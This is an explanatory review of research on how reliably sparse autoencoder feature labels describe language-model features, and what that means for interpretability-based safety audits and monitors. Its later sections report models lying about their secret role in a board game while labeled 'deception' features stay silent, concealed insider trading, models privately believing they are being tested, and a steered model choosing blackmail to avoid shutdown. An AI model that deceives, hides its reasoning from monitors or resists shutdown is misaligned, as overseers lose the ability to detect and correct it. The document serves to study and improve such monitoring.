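Labels are usually based on text that activates a feature, so they contain little information about similar text that doesn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests how often a feature fails to activate on similar text, without using a label. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 texts that activate the feature and writes 10 new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

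Leaving out the label makes the result easier to interpret. If a language model wrote the texts from a label and the feature stayed inactive, the cause could be either the label or the feature. In early trials, adding automated labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers attributed this to labels that were too general and imprecise.

They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. So a small share of the features that looked best explained were inactive on at least half of the text that should have activated them.

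With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If every feature really responded to 80% of suitable texts, about 44 of the 1,347 would still score 0.5 or less. But such a feature would hardly ever score as low as 0.2, so most of the 23 probably have large gaps.

The generated texts could also have been poor imitations. To check this, raters who didn't know which texts were generated compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples. They rated 79% of the 62 texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% for real activating text, and only one as unrelated. This is good evidence that the gaps are in the features rather than in the generated texts. Someone who wrote an accurate label from the examples would expect most of those texts to activate the feature.

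The test covers only a minority of the dictionary. The researchers left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped firing when they shortened the passages. That removed 79% of the features they had sampled. Rare features and features that need long contexts could be more or less sensitive than the ones tested.

One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra. Training rewards the SAE for using few features at a time, so on a passage about algebra it may activate the algebra feature and leave the mathematics feature off. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a feature that appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions. They point out that testing one feature at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because the feature seems to have a single clear meaning.

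Absorption could also explain why sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, and larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity in all seven SAE designs tested. A larger dictionary has more specialized features that can fire in place of general ones. This matters for safety because larger dictionaries are also more likely to contain a feature for a specific danger. A researcher who finds a "harmful requests" feature in a large dictionary can't assume it fires on all harmful requests.

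### The same content in another language

Karne's study tests whether features respond differently to the same Serbian sentence when its alphabet changes, a detail that is easy to describe but rarely included in labels. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one to the other without losing anything. A feature that responds to the meaning of a sentence should respond the same way in either alphabet.

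Karne took 300 sentences on news, travel and general knowledge from a collection of professional translations. Each sentence had four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected where necessary. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts.

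Many features in Gemma 3 27B carry over from one language to another when the meaning stays the same. The overlap between the sets of active features, measured as intersection over union (IoU), averaged 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. It was 0.73 for the same Serbian sentence written in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

Karne then tested individual features using the labels that Neuronpedia provides. A feature counted for a given sentence only if it fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Another language model read its label and removed features that the label described in terms of spelling, formatting or a particular language. The remaining labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "diseases and conditions", and implied that the feature should respond to that content in any language.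 The miss rate measures how often it didn't. Each sentence forms a pair with every feature that qualified for it, and for each layer and each version of the sentences, the miss rate is

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{pairs whose feature is inactive on that version}}{\text{all qualifying pairs}}$$

At layer 53, for example, 1,392 pairs qualified, and the feature was inactive on the Cyrillic version in about 480 of them. The table shows the results with labels written by Claude Sonnet.

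| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate divided by Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of the English paraphrases but an average of 30.1% of the Serbian versions. They missed Serbian in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The feature for "Olympic athletes", for instance, fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

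The gap between Serbian and English comes partly from how Karne selected the features. They had to fire on both an English and a Russian version of the sentence, which gives those languages an advantage, so Karne treats the gap as an upper limit. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is more reliable because neither version was used to select the features.

Karne also recorded activations only on the last token of each sentence. A feature that fires on the word for "Olympic" early in a sentence but is inactive by the end would count as a miss, even though a monitor that reads every token would have detected it. The miss rates therefore don't measure the share of Serbian text that such a monitor would miss.

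The features also kept much of their ability to recognize content. At layer 53, they fired on about 65% of the matching Cyrillic sentences and only about 4% of unrelated ones. A monitor based on such features would work less well in Serbian but would still be useful.

Smaller models show a similar pattern. In the deepest layer tested, the features of Gemma 3 12B missed Cyrillic 1.33 times as often as Latin, and those of the 1B model missed 53.8% of Serbian sentences but 5.9% of English paraphrases. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text that were most common in training. English accounts for roughly 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, with Latin script more common than Cyrillic. Features missed the rarer forms more often, which fits this explanation, though the study doesn't test it directly.

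Karne thinks the problem comes more from the features than from the explainers, because labels by Gemini Flash Lite led to almost the same ratio (1.36) at layer 53. Results were also similar when Karne skipped the step that filters features by their labels. The labels play no part in the calculation without that step, so this supports the view that the gap between scripts comes from the features. But two explainers that work from a feature's strongest examples can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right.

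Karne's hand check suggests many labels were faulty. In the 60 misses, the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences, though with one person judging 60 cases, the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 70%. One feature labeled "emergency preparedness", for example, had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, so it was evidently responding to something its label didn't cover. A substantial part of the misses probably involves both a gap in the feature and an incomplete label.

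Kantamneni and colleagues found a clearer case of a label that was correct but broader than its feature. One feature labeled as mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. They then had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. "Mentions of living rooms in English" would be a better label, but an explainer given only English examples would have no evidence for that restriction.

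The general coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues studied fires on coffee terms in German and Japanese as well as English. Neither its label nor that of the feature that works mainly in English mentions languages, so a reader can't learn of this difference from the labels.

### Labels without causal support

Even a label that predicts activations well may be a poor guide to what a feature does in the model. Huang, Geiger and colleagues found early evidence of this in a sample of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's simulation test. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test sentences that fit their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the sentences that activated the neurons. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about Thursday.

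Within this group, higher simulation scores barely correlated with better results (0.1). The weak correlation is partly expected, because all of the scores were between 0.8 and 1.

The study then tested whether the neurons carry the labeled concept. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete both "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". The researchers ran the second prompt but set selected neurons to the values they had on the first. If those neurons carry the year, the model should output 2001.

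On most tasks, neurons selected by their labels had about as much effect as randomly selected ones. Only neurons labeled as numerical had more. Neurons selected by how closely their activations followed the concept had a much larger effect, and in the first layer, the best 20% of these accounted for 80% of the total effect. The labels were therefore a poor way to find the neurons that carried the concepts.

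Later results are more encouraging, though they come from different tests. The neuron descriptions by Tigges and colleagues predicted firing well, but only in comparison with random text. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test of output effects, labels written from activating examples did better than guessing, so they contain some information about what a feature does, but not much.

Ronge and colleagues got different results from different features. Turning up their general coffee feature changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Turning up a tennis feature slightly changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger setting made it write about tennis. A researcher who had tried only the weaker setting might have concluded that the label was wrong.

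### Features labeled as deception

There is little direct evidence that misleading labels have caused people to miss dangerous behavior. Most documented errors involve harmless concepts such as coffee, and Karne's example of a "deception" feature that responds less in Russian and Serbian than in English is hypothetical.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, come closer to a real case. They adapted a board game in which one player secretly leads the fascist side and has to win the others' trust. They gave each model a record of about five rounds of play, told it that it was the secret leader, and had it respond when the other players asked which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

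The researchers then examined SAE features of a Gemma 2 model during these lies. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples, so a monitor relying on them would usually have missed the lies. Only one relevant feature, labeled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

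They also adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. Turning them down as far as the tool allowed did not stop the model from lying about its role. The same method worked on a feature for bananas, which suggests the tool was working.

The problem with the deception features is less clear. The labels may be inaccurate, or the model may produce lies through many features that no single label describes. DeLeeuw and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The labels may also be correct in a narrower sense than a reader would assume. For example, there is no reason to expect a feature for misinformation in the news to respond to a board game. Similarly, a feature labeled "deception and betrayal" could respond to stories about people who deceive each other without contributing to the model's own false statements. Explainers work from passages of text, which give them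 little basis for distinguishing the two.

The setting was also unusual because DeLeeuw and colleagues told the models to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, in a kind of game where lying is normal. A model might represent that kind of lie differently from an attempt to mislead a user. The researchers also found the same features mostly inactive on some examples of a model concealing insider trading, which is closer to a real concern. But they describe their results as preliminary, and some models played only a few games.

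In another part of their study, they gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared feature activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The features with the largest differences included ones labeled "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". A person searching the labels for signs of misconduct would probably skip both, and so could miss a relevant feature.

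However, these features may have nothing to do with misconduct and could just reflect how the prompts or responses describe a trade. The researchers also picked them from the same cases they used to show the difference. To find out whether such a feature helps cause the illegal trade, researchers would have to change its activation and see whether the model's decision changes.

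## Telling a bad label from a feature with no clear meaning

A feature can score low because its label is wrong or because its activating examples have no pattern. A new label would fix only the first problem. To tell which problem a feature has, a reviewer can start by testing the examples without the label.

### Intruder detection

Jedryszek and Crook's test of their protein model is a version of intruder detection. Paulo and Belrose (*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, 2025) adapted this method from an older exercise in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list.

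In each trial, a person or a language model sees five passages of 32 tokens and tries to find the intruder, the one passage that doesn't activate the feature. The other four all come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, and their active tokens are marked. The intruder activates other features, and random tokens in it are marked, about as many as the other passages have marked on average. Guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

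Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features from four SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% among the strongest activations. Their accuracy was over 80% for a third of the features and under 30% for about one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in nearly the same order as the researchers did (Spearman correlation 0.85). But it was usually less accurate, so a person may see a pattern where a model fails the test. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time. Anyone who used it as the evaluator would conclude that hardly any feature has a pattern.

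The test helps explain why a label scored low. If evaluators can find the intruder, the other passages have something in common that the label probably missed. If they can't, the passages have no pattern visible in 32 tokens. A meaningless feature would produce this result, but so would many output features and some dense ones.

Weak activations are harder to interpret. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for a feature's strongest tenth of activations than for its weakest. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of its range. If a feature had a single yes-or-no meaning, strong and weak passages would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among four strong ones 51% of the time, so for many features they do look different. It found a strong passage among four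 weak ones only about 13% of the time, perhaps because weak passages have too little in common for anything to stand out. A reviewer could therefore overestimate how clear a feature's meaning is by reading only its strongest examples, or underestimate it by reading only weak ones.

A feature can also pass the test for a shallow reason. The intruder's marks are on random tokens, so an evaluator may only need to notice that four passages have the same word marked and the fifth does not. In the protein version of the test, a rule based only on the marked amino acids did about as well as Claude, so Jedryszek and Crook suggest using intruders with the same amino acids marked. For text, that would mean marking the same word in a passage where the feature is inactive, so the evaluator has to recognize the context.

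Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the evaluator with an embedding model of only 22 million parameters. It measures whether a new activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones:

$$\Delta_{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos(q^{+}, e_i^{+}) - \cos(q^{+}, e_i^{-})\Big]$$

Here $q^{+}$ is the new passage's vector, and $e_i^{+}$ and $e_i^{-}$ are the vectors of the activating and non-activating passages. The method is very fast, but its correlation with human accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude. It compares whole passages and is not very sensitive to the marked token, so it would probably give low scores to many features that respond to a particular word. A low score is therefore a poor basis for deciding that a feature has no pattern.

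### Four scores for one label

Intruder detection can show that a label missed something, but not what was wrong with it. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each label four scores meant to identify the problem.

| Score | Procedure | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the feature's activations on them are compared with those on random text | The label is too imprecise, or wrong |
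| Responsiveness | A language model rates real passages for whether they fit the label, and the ratings are compared with the activations | Passages that fit the label don't activate the feature more than others do |
| Purity | Same ratings, with a penalty for strong activations on passages that don't fit | The feature also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | The model writes text with the feature turned up or down, and a language model checks for the labeled concept | The feature doesn't make the model write about the concept |

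Clarity and responsiveness both use this formula:

$$G = \big|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

where $a_c$ is the activation on a passage that fits the label and $a_n$ is the activation on one that doesn't. If the fitting passage has the higher activation in 90% of pairs, $G$ is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if that happens in only 10% of pairs, because a neuron can represent a concept with negative activations.

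For purity, the method ranks the passages by activation and calculates the average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

Here $r_j$ and $p_j$ are the recall and precision after the first $j$ passages. If only the first and third of three passages fit the label, the result is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or 0.83.

Faithfulness compares the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is off, $R_0$, with the highest share at any other setting, $R_{\max}$:

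$$F = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}$$

An increase from 5% to 24% gives a score of 0.2.

The scores are more informative together than separately. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Clarity was low because texts about belts don't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were high because the strongly activating passages did mention belts. This label needs to be narrower. Another feature responds to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered both clarity and purity. This feature is itself mixed, so rewriting the label would help less.

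The scores don't always separate the two causes so well. A third feature had low purity because it responds to several things and its label named only the main one. A fourth had low purity and low responsiveness because its label was too broad. A reviewer who saw only the low purity would have to read the passages to find out which problem each feature had.

Puri and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 random features or neurons at a time from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the averages for labels they wrote and for labels from Neuronpedia.

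| Unit | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Own | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Own | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Both sets of labels describe the same features in a given dictionary, so the rise in clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 must come from the labels. Some of the Neuronpedia labels therefore scored low because the explainer described the features poorly. The size of the gain is less certain, because Puri and colleagues had used their own scores to improve the prompt for their labels. The larger dictionary scored worse with both sets of labels. Puri and colleagues suggest that its features represent finer distinctions,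 which are harder to put into words.

Many SAE features, such as the one labeled "belt", had low clarity but moderate or high responsiveness and purity. A pipeline that tested labels by generating text from them would flag these features, although their labels are close to correct.

The method also depends on a language model's ratings. GPT-4o mini, the usual evaluator, matched GPT-4o on 93% of passages that GPT-4o rated as having no trace of the concept and 79% of those where it rated the concept as clearly present, but on only 45% of those in between. The formulas leave out the in-between ratings, which limits the effect of these disagreements. Faithfulness counts only increases in a concept, so it can't detect a feature that suppresses one.

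All of these scores require a label, and a completely wrong label for a clear feature would score as badly on them as any label for a feature with no pattern. The intruder test is better for telling these cases apart because it doesn't use a label.

### DECODE

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to let people sort the features of a whole dictionary by the cause of failure. They tested it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

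For each feature, the system shows 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of the feature's range of activation strengths. It also shows labels written by three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), along with each label's fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. Llama produced the fuzzing and detection scores.

The system also measures how far the explainers agree. It splits each label into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates

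$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k}\frac{|E_k| - 1}{2}\sum_{(e,j)\in C_k} w_{e,j}$$

where $C_k$ is a group of phrases, $|E_k|$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in it, and $w_{e,j}$ is 1 divided by the number of phrases in explainer $e$'s label. The score is 1 if all three explainers express the same ideas. If two give the same one-phrase label and the third gives a different one, it is ⅓. Agreement is evidence that a pattern exists, but three language models can also make the same mistake.

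The review has three stages. In the first, the expert compares pairs of features with similar directions and looks for concepts that the SAE has divided arbitrarily. For example, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, so only a side-by-side comparison revealed the problem.

In the second stage, the expert decides whether a feature's labels match its passages. If they don't, the expert looks for the cause in the third stage: the labels missed a pattern in spelling or word parts, they missed a shared topic or tone, or the passages have no pattern.

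A classifier learns from the expert's decisions and applies them to the rest of the dictionary. In the last two stages, it uses 11 numbers per feature, based on the scores, the explainers' agreement and the activations. The system selects features for the expert to judge, starting with typical ones, then ones that are difficult for the classifier, and finally ones where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it.

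Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience did the review, which took each of them about two hours. The table shows the number of features in each category, combining hand judgments with the classifier's results.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Missed spelling or word part | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
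| Missed topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Concept divided arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

On these figures, only 10% to 16% of the features that reached one of the last stage's three failure categories had a pattern that the explainers missed, and the other 84% to 90% had no pattern to find. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would help much more than improving the explainers' prompts.

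They also tested a rule that used only scores and fixed cut-offs, without the experts. It caught 10% of the features with no coherent pattern and classified 58% of them as well explained, while the experts' sessions caught 67% to 87%. However, the 58% is partly a result of a lenient rule, which accepted labels with an average score as low as 0.35, although guessing gives 0.5 on each of the three tests. A stricter cut-off would pass fewer incoherent features but also reject more good labels.

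The experts made little use of the scores. One ignored them, another said they had hardly influenced any decision, and the third checked them only to confirm a judgment and never changed one because of them.

The order in which the experts read the evidence mattered more. One expert read the explainers' shared phrases before the passages. For a feature with the shared phrase "missing", the expert looked for that word, found few examples and rejected the labels. The expert later saw that the passages expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and accepted the labels. The expert reversed two other decisions like this. The two who read the passages first made no such reversals. This is a good reason for a reviewer to read the passages before the label, though three people are too few to be sure.

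### How reliable the DECODE verdicts are

Each expert placed only 85 to 106 features in one of the five final categories by hand. The classifier categorized the rest, more than 99% of the dictionary.

To check the verdicts, one of the DECODE researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 separately judged the 233 features that at least one expert had placed by hand. The researcher then read Claude's reasons and settled the final answer. Kim and colleagues compared each set of verdicts with these answers using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories:

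$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c + R_c}$$

$P_c$ and $R_c$ are the precision and recall for category $c$. All categories have equal weight, so the two in which the explainers missed a pattern account for 40% of the total weight, although they contain only 27 of the 233 features.

| Verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule using only scores | 0.36 |
| One expert's session | 0.37–0.41 |
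| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert's hand judgments only | 0.60–0.65 |
| Classifier's verdicts only | 0.23–0.29 |

Combining the experts helped mainly because it replaced the classifier's verdicts with hand judgments. With all three experts, every feature in the test had at least one hand judgment. The 0.62 therefore measures how well experts agree with the reference answers on features they have examined. It doesn't apply to the roughly 16,000 other features, whose verdicts come from the classifiers.

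The classifier may do better on those features than the 0.23 to 0.29 implies, because the system deliberately showed the experts difficult cases. But of the features the experts placed by hand in the last stage's three failure categories, they judged that the explainers had missed a pattern in 19% to 31%, about twice the share in the full results. These judgments can't replace the full results, because they are few (21 to 31 per expert) and not a random sample. They do suggest that the classifier might too often label features as having no pattern.

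The experts' agreement on the large categories is somewhat reassuring. In all three sessions, they put 43% to 46% of features in the category with no coherent pattern. But the sessions used the same passages, labels and type of classifier, so the results could share an error. The experts also disagreed widely on which kind of pattern the explainers had missed.

A simple way to get a better estimate would be to have experts judge a random sample of features by hand. With 400 features, the sampling error would be about five percentage points either way. Each expert would need six hours at 0.9 minutes per feature, which is roughly what the later stages took.

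Even a perfect sample would not settle what "no coherent pattern" means. The experts saw only activating passages and labels, but some features make sense only from the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature, "reputation", in a layer next to layer 31. Kim and colleagues accept that output features, and features with several meanings, may need separate categories. One expert wanted to type in new text and see whether it activated the feature, which would also help with doubtful cases. The 43% to 46% is therefore best read as an estimate of how many features look incoherent when judged from 20 passages.

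### What an audit might find

Suppose an auditor wants to find 100 safety-relevant features in a dictionary of 100,000. The labels reveal 70 of them. Another 20 have bland labels with passing scores, and the last 10 are among 20,000 features flagged as unexplained. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much work each group would take at 0.9 minutes per feature.

| Group | Features in group | Relevant features | Expected finds in 1,000 random reviews | Time to review all |
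|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unexplained | 20,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 300 hours |
| Passing label that reveals nothing relevant | 79,930 | 20 | 0.25 | 1,200 hours |

Reviewing 1,000 flagged features at random would take 15 hours and find an average of 0.5 relevant features, with about a 60% chance of finding none. Reviewing all 20,000 would take one person seven and a half working weeks and still miss the 20 with bland labels.

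The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every relevant feature. If the reviewer misses some, or if the auditor ranks the features first, the expected number of finds is

$$E = s\,K\,L\,\frac{n}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of features in the group, $K$ is the number of relevant ones, $n$ is the number reviewed, and $s$ is the chance of recognizing a relevant feature. $L$ is how many times more common relevant features are among the reviewed features than in the group as a whole. To find five of the ten in 1,000 reviews, a perfect reviewer would need a ranking with an $L$ of 10. A reviewer who recognizes half of them would need an $L$ of 20, the highest value possible here, with all ten at the top of the list.

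DECODE's results suggest that the auditor could also shorten the work by using an intruder test to choose which flagged features to read. If 10% to 16% of flagged features have a pattern that the explainer missed, and the test could pick them out, the auditor would need 30 to 48 hours to read the resulting 2,000 to 3,200 features. But this would discard any relevant feature whose passages have nothing visible in common.

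### Choosing which features to review first

An auditor can run the model on risky prompts, such as ones that give it an opportunity to deceive someone, and on ordinary prompts, then look first at the features that are active much more often on the risky ones. This takes little compute because each run records every feature at once.

Chance would produce only a few false leads. If each of the 20,000 flagged features were active on 3% of prompts, risky or not, only about 17 would be active on ten or more of 100 risky prompts by chance. The choice of ordinary prompts is a greater concern. If the risky prompts are all about finance and the ordinary ones aren't, the top of the list will be full of finance features, so the ordinary prompts should match the risky ones in topic and format. Features that are active only during behavior the prompts don't elicit won't appear on the list.

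A feature can also be active without affecting the result. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that look almost identical. Both respond to "green" in text about code and promote words for green. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary similar to an SAE but with features that can write to several later layers. Both were active when the model answered a question about the color of grass. Turning down one changed the answer from green to red, while turning down the other had no effect.

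The researchers then looked at which later features each one influences. The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green instead, turning down this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A feature that has no effect on one question may therefore determine the answer to another, so the result of a causal test applies only to the prompts an auditor tries.

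These connections can also help rank features. The team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and the team had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. In the scores below, 0 means the correct feature always came first, and a random order would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the correct feature |
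|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the information most explainers use, the ranking was hardly better than random. The researchers chose features that look alike, so an ordinary set would be easier. Adding the later features helped, but even the best result is too weak to replace a direct test. Anthropic presents this as preliminary work, and ten groups is a small sample.

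The same approach worked in one case closer to a real audit. The team tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI system could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Turning up one feature made it choose blackmail, and turning up the others had no effect. Only that feature connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it.

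Turning features down would have revealed nothing here, because the model was already refusing. An auditor has to turn a feature up to learn what it could cause, though turning it up far enough can produce behavior that would never occur in normal use.

Testing 20,000 features on 100 prompts each would take two million runs of the model. Ranking the features by their activity on the risky prompts and testing only the top 1,000 would reduce this to 100,000 runs. The shortlist would exclude features that are inactive on those prompts but could cause harm elsewhere.

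A strict filter can remove features that have a clear meaning. In Jedryszek and Crook's study, keeping only the features that reappeared when they retrained the SAE removed four of the five that corresponded to functional sites in proteins, such as places where a protein binds zinc. Those were among the most specific features in the study. The filter based on amino acid type kept four of the five and required no retraining. Ranking features is safer than filtering them because the auditor can continue down the list if there is time.

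The auditor could also rank all 100,000 features by activity, not only the flagged ones. In the imaginary audit, twice as many of the 30 missing features have bland labels as have flags, and a full ranking would give the auditor a chance of finding any of them. The runs on risky prompts already record the activity of both groups.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its former main goal of explaining everything in a model by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how those parts work together. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's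 team described a similar change from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Part of the reason is urgency. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write down less of their reasoning, people who want to catch misbehavior will have to rely more on the models' internal activity. Anthropic also needs to investigate past incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, and this often requires finding out why a model acted as it did.

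The natural language autoencoder turns a network's activity into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines, in some cases without access to the model's training data.

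An investigator with such a tool can start from a suspicious action and read descriptions of the activity behind it, without first reviewing 20,000 flagged features. The tool is better suited to investigating known incidents than to searching for unknown dangers, because someone still has to choose which activity to read. The descriptions can also be false, and a fluent paragraph gives less warning of a problem than a feature's low score does. Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defense.
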